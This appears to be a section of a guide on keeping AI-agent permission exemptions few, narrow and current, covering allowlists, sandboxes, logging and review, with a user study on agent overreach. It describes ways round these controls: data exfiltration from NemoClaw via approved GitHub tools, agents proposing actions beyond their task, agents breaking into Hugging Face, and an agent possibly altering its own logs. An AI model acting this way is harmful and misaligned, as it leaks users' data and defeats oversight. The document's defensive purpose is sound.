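An auditor can still test a reviewer by asking it about actions that no agent has proposed. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ajar* with five systems for controlling agents, including auto mode. For example, if a user asks an agent to update a rent payment, Ajar checks whether the system would also let the agent redirect a different payment to a stranger. Its scores give more weight to more harmful actions. The scores changed with the model making the decisions, and even when the researchers repeated the same questions.

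Prose is therefore better than a pattern for explaining why an exemption exists, but worse for proving what it covers. The difference is smaller for broad patterns, since a rule that allows an interpreter doesn't show what the next script will do either. An organisation that relies on written exceptions would need to repeat tests like Ajar's whenever the wording or the classifier's model changes, and run each one more than once.

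## How can exemptions be kept few, narrow and current?

Any exemption, whether a command pattern or a plain sentence, needs upkeep from request to removal. Firewall administrators can follow written standards for this work, and much of the advice for AI agents resembles them. The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), from the card industry's standards council, PCI SSC, applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Scarfone and Hoffman's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (2009), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives more general advice, and NIST still lists it as the final version. Neither text reports experiments, so these practices are customary rather than tested. Researchers have tested a few similar practices on agents, mainly to do with scope and approval.

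### Asking for an exemption

PCI SSC requires a business to list every kind of traffic that its firewalls let through, with a business reason and an approval for each. Under a control in NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in The Aerospace Corporation's *SC-7(4)*, an organisation records the need for each exception to its traffic rules on outside telecommunications services and how long that need will last. A reviewer who finds "uploads for the June release" on a list in September can ask whether the exemption is still needed, whereas the entry `python:*` doesn't show why it was added or when it should end.

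*PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes advisory guidance on AI systems that PCI SSC published in October 2026. The council recommends deciding what a system is for, and what it may do and read, before choosing or deploying it. It also warns against combining access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one system. If a job needs all three, the organisation should divide it among agents with different permissions. Whether an exemption request is reasonable therefore depends on what the agent can already do. Web access may be harmless for an agent that reads only public documentation, but it gives an agent that also reads customer records a way to send them out.

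Some exemptions are unnecessary. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends letting an agent read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files, while the operating system blocks writes elsewhere. The user then has fewer routine actions to exempt one by one.

Asking for a reason adds very little work for an administrator. It may achieve less with a developer in the middle of a task, who can type anything to get past the question. No published study seems to have tested whether agent users create fewer exemptions when they have to justify them.

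### Limiting what it covers

Users who turn on internet access for Codex's cloud agents can start with an empty allowlist, the "Common Dependencies" preset or every domain, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The preset contains 71 domains, mostly code hosts, package registries and the sites of software projects. A Python project needs only a few of them, but the preset also lets the agent contact registries for Ruby, Haskell and Swift. An empty list is safer, though OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains may take some trial and error.

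Users can also restrict the request method, which is the type of request an agent sends to a website. Codex can permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information, and block methods such as POST and DELETE, which normally send or change something.

NVIDIA's open-source sandbox OpenShell also checks which program is making the connection. NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* (2026) explains that each rule pairs certain destinations with certain programs, and a connection succeeds only if its destination and program match the same rule. For example, a rule that only lets git contact GitHub doesn't let git contact other sites or let other programs contact GitHub. For some services, OpenShell can also decrypt a request and check which path, or part of the site, it is for.

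Each of these limits leaves a gap that another may cover.

| Limit | What it can block | What may still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact host | Other customers' storage at the same cloud company | Data sent to a stranger's account on the permitted host |
| Path | Other accounts on the same site | Data sent to the permitted account, if outsiders can read it |
| Request method | Uploads, such as publishing a package | Data hidden in the address of a download request |
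| Calling program | A malicious script that contacts the site itself | Data sent by an approved program on the script's behalf |

Researchers at Lasso showed that the gap in the last row is real. NVIDIA's NemoClaw can also limit which programs may reach a site, but they still got files out of it by using approved GitHub tools. The limit is especially weak if the approved program is an interpreter such as Python, because every script it runs connects as Python.

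NVIDIA describes OpenShell's design but gives no test results, and there seems to be no published comparison of how much data leaks under each kind of limit. There is slightly better evidence that people will accept narrow permissions. In the study of 16 agent users, participants chose standing permissions with a limited scope far more often than they had chosen "Always Allow".

### Deciding who may approve it

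PCI SSC requires approval for every change to a firewall's configuration, and advises that the people who approve openings in the firewall be independent of those who manage it. On a developer's laptop, however, the same person usually requests an exemption, approves it and benefits from it. Centrally managed settings can take the most dangerous decisions away from that person.

NVIDIA recommends arranging permissions in four tiers:

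1. The company blocks access to critical files, and no user can override this.
2. The agent works freely in its workspace, except on configuration files.
3. An allowlist permits specific operations that the agent needs elsewhere.
4. Everything else needs the user's approval each time.

The order limits the harm a tired user can do. If the company has blocked a folder of passwords, the user can't give the agent access to it by clicking "yes" or adding an allow rule.

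Claude Code can enforce much of this. Anthropic says deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass mode. Administrators can turn off auto mode for a whole organisation. Sessions already in auto mode now leave it when the new setting arrives, whereas in older versions they stayed in it until they ended. A project's settings files can't put a session into auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't switch off a user's prompts this way.

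The list itself also needs protection. NVIDIA recommends preventing agents from changing their own configuration files, even if the user approves, so that a person must make any changes by hand. PCI SSC similarly requires businesses to secure their firewalls' configuration files against unauthorised access.

Central control is also risky because one careless entry can affect every developer. Central deny rules still compare only text, so the operating system should enforce the most important limits. These rules don't depend on anyone's judgement when a request arrives, but this argument for them is mostly logical. No published trial seems to have measured how much harm they prevent.

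### When users write the rules themselves

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan tested what happens when ordinary users set the limits. In August 2026, Yan recruited US adults who didn't work in software and had them supervise a simulated assistant for one scripted day. The user's task required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond it.

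One group of users approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. Members of the third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | Model decided some | Wrote their own rules |
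|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. The difference from the second group was about 15 points but was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

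Participants wrote 140 rules and set 114 of them to "ask", which left the decision for later. They made the decision in advance for only 26 rules, setting 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. "Never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions, but they also blocked 11 that the task required.

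The private information category shows why people hesitate to decide in advance. Every action of this kind in the scripted day went beyond the task, so choosing "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task needed. The participants couldn't know that, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

The experiment doesn't show why the rule writers approved so many actions at the prompts. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, though all three groups reported feeling in control. The rule writers saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask", so their approval rate isn't directly comparable with the other groups' rates. Nothing real was at stake, and the sessions took about 11 minutes. Late in the study, Yan added people to the rule-writing group but not to the other two, although the original random sample gave a similar result.

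We can't infer much from these results about specific deny rules written by an administrator. But they do show that "ask" is weaker than it appears, because its protection depends on what the user does later. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, an assistant could offer a narrower rule for the user to confirm. For example, it might stop asking about messages to one colleague but keep asking about new recipients. NVIDIA warns against ever saving approvals for actions that would break the sandbox's limits, because an attacker can exploit an approval that the user gave for a good reason. A team could follow both suggestions by saving approvals only for actions within those limits.

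### Recording what it lets through

An exempted action should still leave a record. Nobody examined the action beforehand, so the record may be an investigator's only way to find out what happened. Records also let a reviewer see whether anyone still uses an exemption and whether the agent has started using it for something new.

Firewall administrators disagree about how much to log. According to NIST, some log every connection they accept to check that no unwanted traffic gets through, while others consider such records too numerous to be worth the resources. For agents, recording only what the guardrails block would be risky. OpenShell logs each connection it refuses, with the destination, the program and the reason, which helps reveal failed attempts. But if an agent leaks a file through an approved site, the leak will appear only in records of permitted connections.

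NIST recommends sending logs to a central system as well as keeping them locally. This matters even more for agents, because an agent that can change the user's files may be able to alter the log of its own actions if the only copy is local. NIST also suggests alerting administrators when anyone changes or disables a firewall rule, and a company could do the same for new allow rules.

Records help most when someone checks them promptly. NIST advises administrators to monitor logs and alerts continuously. Since its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever its most capable models have access to tools during training or testing.

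### Reviewing the list

PCI SSC requires businesses to review their firewalls' configurations at least every six months, and to remove or update any that no longer have a business justification. It suggests more frequent reviews where the rules change often. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that version 4.0.1 of the standard was still current in June 2026, when the council invited comments on it.

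NIST advises administrators to review firewall rules regularly instead of waiting for an audit or an emergency, but it sets no fixed interval. Each review should cover every change since the last one, including who made it and why. NIST also recommends occasional audits by outsiders and, where a firewall has them, automatic tools that find redundant rules. Its security control on exceptions also lets each organisation choose how often to review them, but requires the organisation to remove any that no longer serve a stated need.

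Six months may be too long between reviews of an agent's settings. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" twice a week will have created 52 rules by the first review, probably without recording a reason for any of them. More frequent reviews would be shorter, and the developer would be more likely to remember what each rule was for.

Hit counts, the number of times each rule has matched, can help a reviewer decide where to begin. A rule with no matches may be unnecessary, or it may serve a rare job. If a job comes up at random times, about four times a year on average, the chance that its rule matches nothing is e⁻¹, or about 37%, over three months and e⁻⁴, or about 2%, over a full year. A reviewer with only three months of records should therefore ask someone before deleting an unused rule.

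A high match count doesn't justify a rule either. Most of the matches for a rule that allows an interpreter may come from one script that could have had its own rule.

### Setting an expiry date

Expiry dates deal with rules that everyone has forgotten. In an example from GIAC, a body that certifies security specialists, an administrator adds a firewall rule with the comment "Added 5/6/03, delete on 11/6/03". GIAC points out that six months later, somebody still has to remember the comment and know whether deleting the rule will cause an outage. If software enforces the date, nobody has to remember the comment, but somebody still has to know whether the deletion is safe.

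If a computer connects to both the internet and the systems that hold card data, PCI SSC forbids its user to switch off its security controls unless management authorises it, case by case and for a limited period. PCI SSC also advises businesses to set up alerts that trigger when administrators disable the controls on their own machines. A company could likewise permit bypass mode for one task and turn it off afterwards.

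The main drawback of expiry dates is the work of renewing rules. If every rule lasts 90 days, a team with 40 rules will get about 160 renewal requests a year. People may approve these as automatically as they approve other prompts, so expiry dates work best on short lists. A team could also give broad or temporary rules a few days and narrow, routine ones a year.

No published trial appears to have measured whether expiry dates or scheduled reviews reduce harm from AI agents, or how long they keep a list short. The firewall clean-up lost its benefit within two years, which suggests that a single review isn't enough but doesn't show how often reviews should be repeated.

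### A review of 40 rules

Suppose a small software company has 40 allow rules in its shared Claude Code settings and six months of event records. The records don't identify which rule allowed each action, so a reviewer compares the recorded commands with the list of rules.

| Group | Rules | Decision | Allow rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | 5 | Delete 2 and replace the other 3 with 4 narrower rules | 4 |
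| Duplicated | 9 | Delete all 9 | 0 |
| Unused | 12 | Delete 9, change 2 to "ask" and keep 1 | 1 |
| Justified | 14 | Keep, and record a reason, an owner and a review date | 14 |
| Total | 40 | | 19 |

The reviewer begins with the broad rules. Two allow whole shells that nobody on the team needs to exempt, so she deletes them. She replaces `python:*` with separate rules for the two scripts that the team runs. The other two broad rules allow every command of a development tool and of a package manager, so she narrows each to the command that runs the tests. The agent could still rewrite one of the scripts, so she stores them where it can't edit them. Checking each script's fingerprint before it runs would also work.

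The duplicates are exact commands that a wider but acceptable rule already covers. She had to deal with the overly broad rules before looking for duplicates, because if `python:*` had still been on the list, the exact rule for the chart script would have looked redundant. She might then have deleted the exact rule and kept `python:*`, or deleted both and brought back prompts for a routine job.

She then asks the team about the 12 unused rules. Nobody can give a reason for nine of them, so she deletes those. Two are for yearly reports that someone always runs in person, so she changes them to "ask", which adds two prompts a year. The last one lets an unattended agent restore a backup if a server fails at night. Without the rule, Claude Code would block the command because nobody would be there to answer a prompt, so she keeps it and schedules a test.

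Deleting a rule is usually less risky for agent users than for firewall administrators. If a reviewer deletes a rule that is still needed, the command goes back to the user or the classifier for approval. Only unattended jobs risk an outage. A cautious reviewer can change a doubtful rule to "ask" for a few weeks and delete it if it triggers no prompts.

The list is now less than half as long, but its length is a poor measure of the improvement. Deleting the nine duplicates will make the next review quicker, but it didn't change what the agent may do. Most of the reduction in risk came from changes to five rules, and a review that looked only for unused rules might have left all five unchanged.

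### When a strict list makes people switch it off

Strict lists interrupt people, and people who are interrupted too often may turn the protection off. A looser list could therefore be safer if people are more likely to keep it on. Some evidence supports this objection to strict lists. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and Adversa AI notes that people often turn containers off where they are inconvenient.

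A simple calculation shows how many people would have to give up. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful actions, a loose list lets through 30, a strict list lets through 10, and having no protection lets through all 100. If a share *q* of users switch the strict list off, the average number that get through is:

10(1 − *q*) + 100*q* = 10 + 90*q*

This equals 30 when *q* is about 22%, so if more than 22% of users give up, the company would have been better off with the loose list. The numbers are invented, but they show that a strict list can fail even if most people keep it. A sandbox that prevented 60% of the harm in every case would leave the 22% threshold unchanged but reduce the damage among users who gave up from 100 to 40.

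An administrator can respond by locking the settings so nobody can turn them off. This works for the tools the company manages, but employees may switch to tools it doesn't. PCI SSC tells organisations in its AI guidance to look for "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval. An unmanaged agent on a personal account may have none of the company's rules or logs.

Reducing the interruptions is more promising. NVIDIA's tiers are meant to make prompts rare, since most work happens inside the workspace and a narrow allowlist covers the usual exceptions. An automatic reviewer can handle much of the rest. An agent can still damage files in its workspace, and a reviewer will miss some harmful actions, but both approaches avoid asking a person about every routine command.

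Not every restriction interrupts people. Blocking uploads to the package registry produces no prompts during honest work on a project that never publishes packages, and neither does keeping the agent away from passwords it doesn't need. But requiring approval for every test run would interrupt the developer all day and prevent very little. A team can therefore be strict about dangerous, rarely needed actions and lenient about routine work inside a sandbox.

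A company that tightens its list can also compare the share of sessions that run with the protection off before and after the change. If that share rises sharply, the stricter list may be doing more harm than good, and the prompts that users answer most often are the first place to look for the cause.
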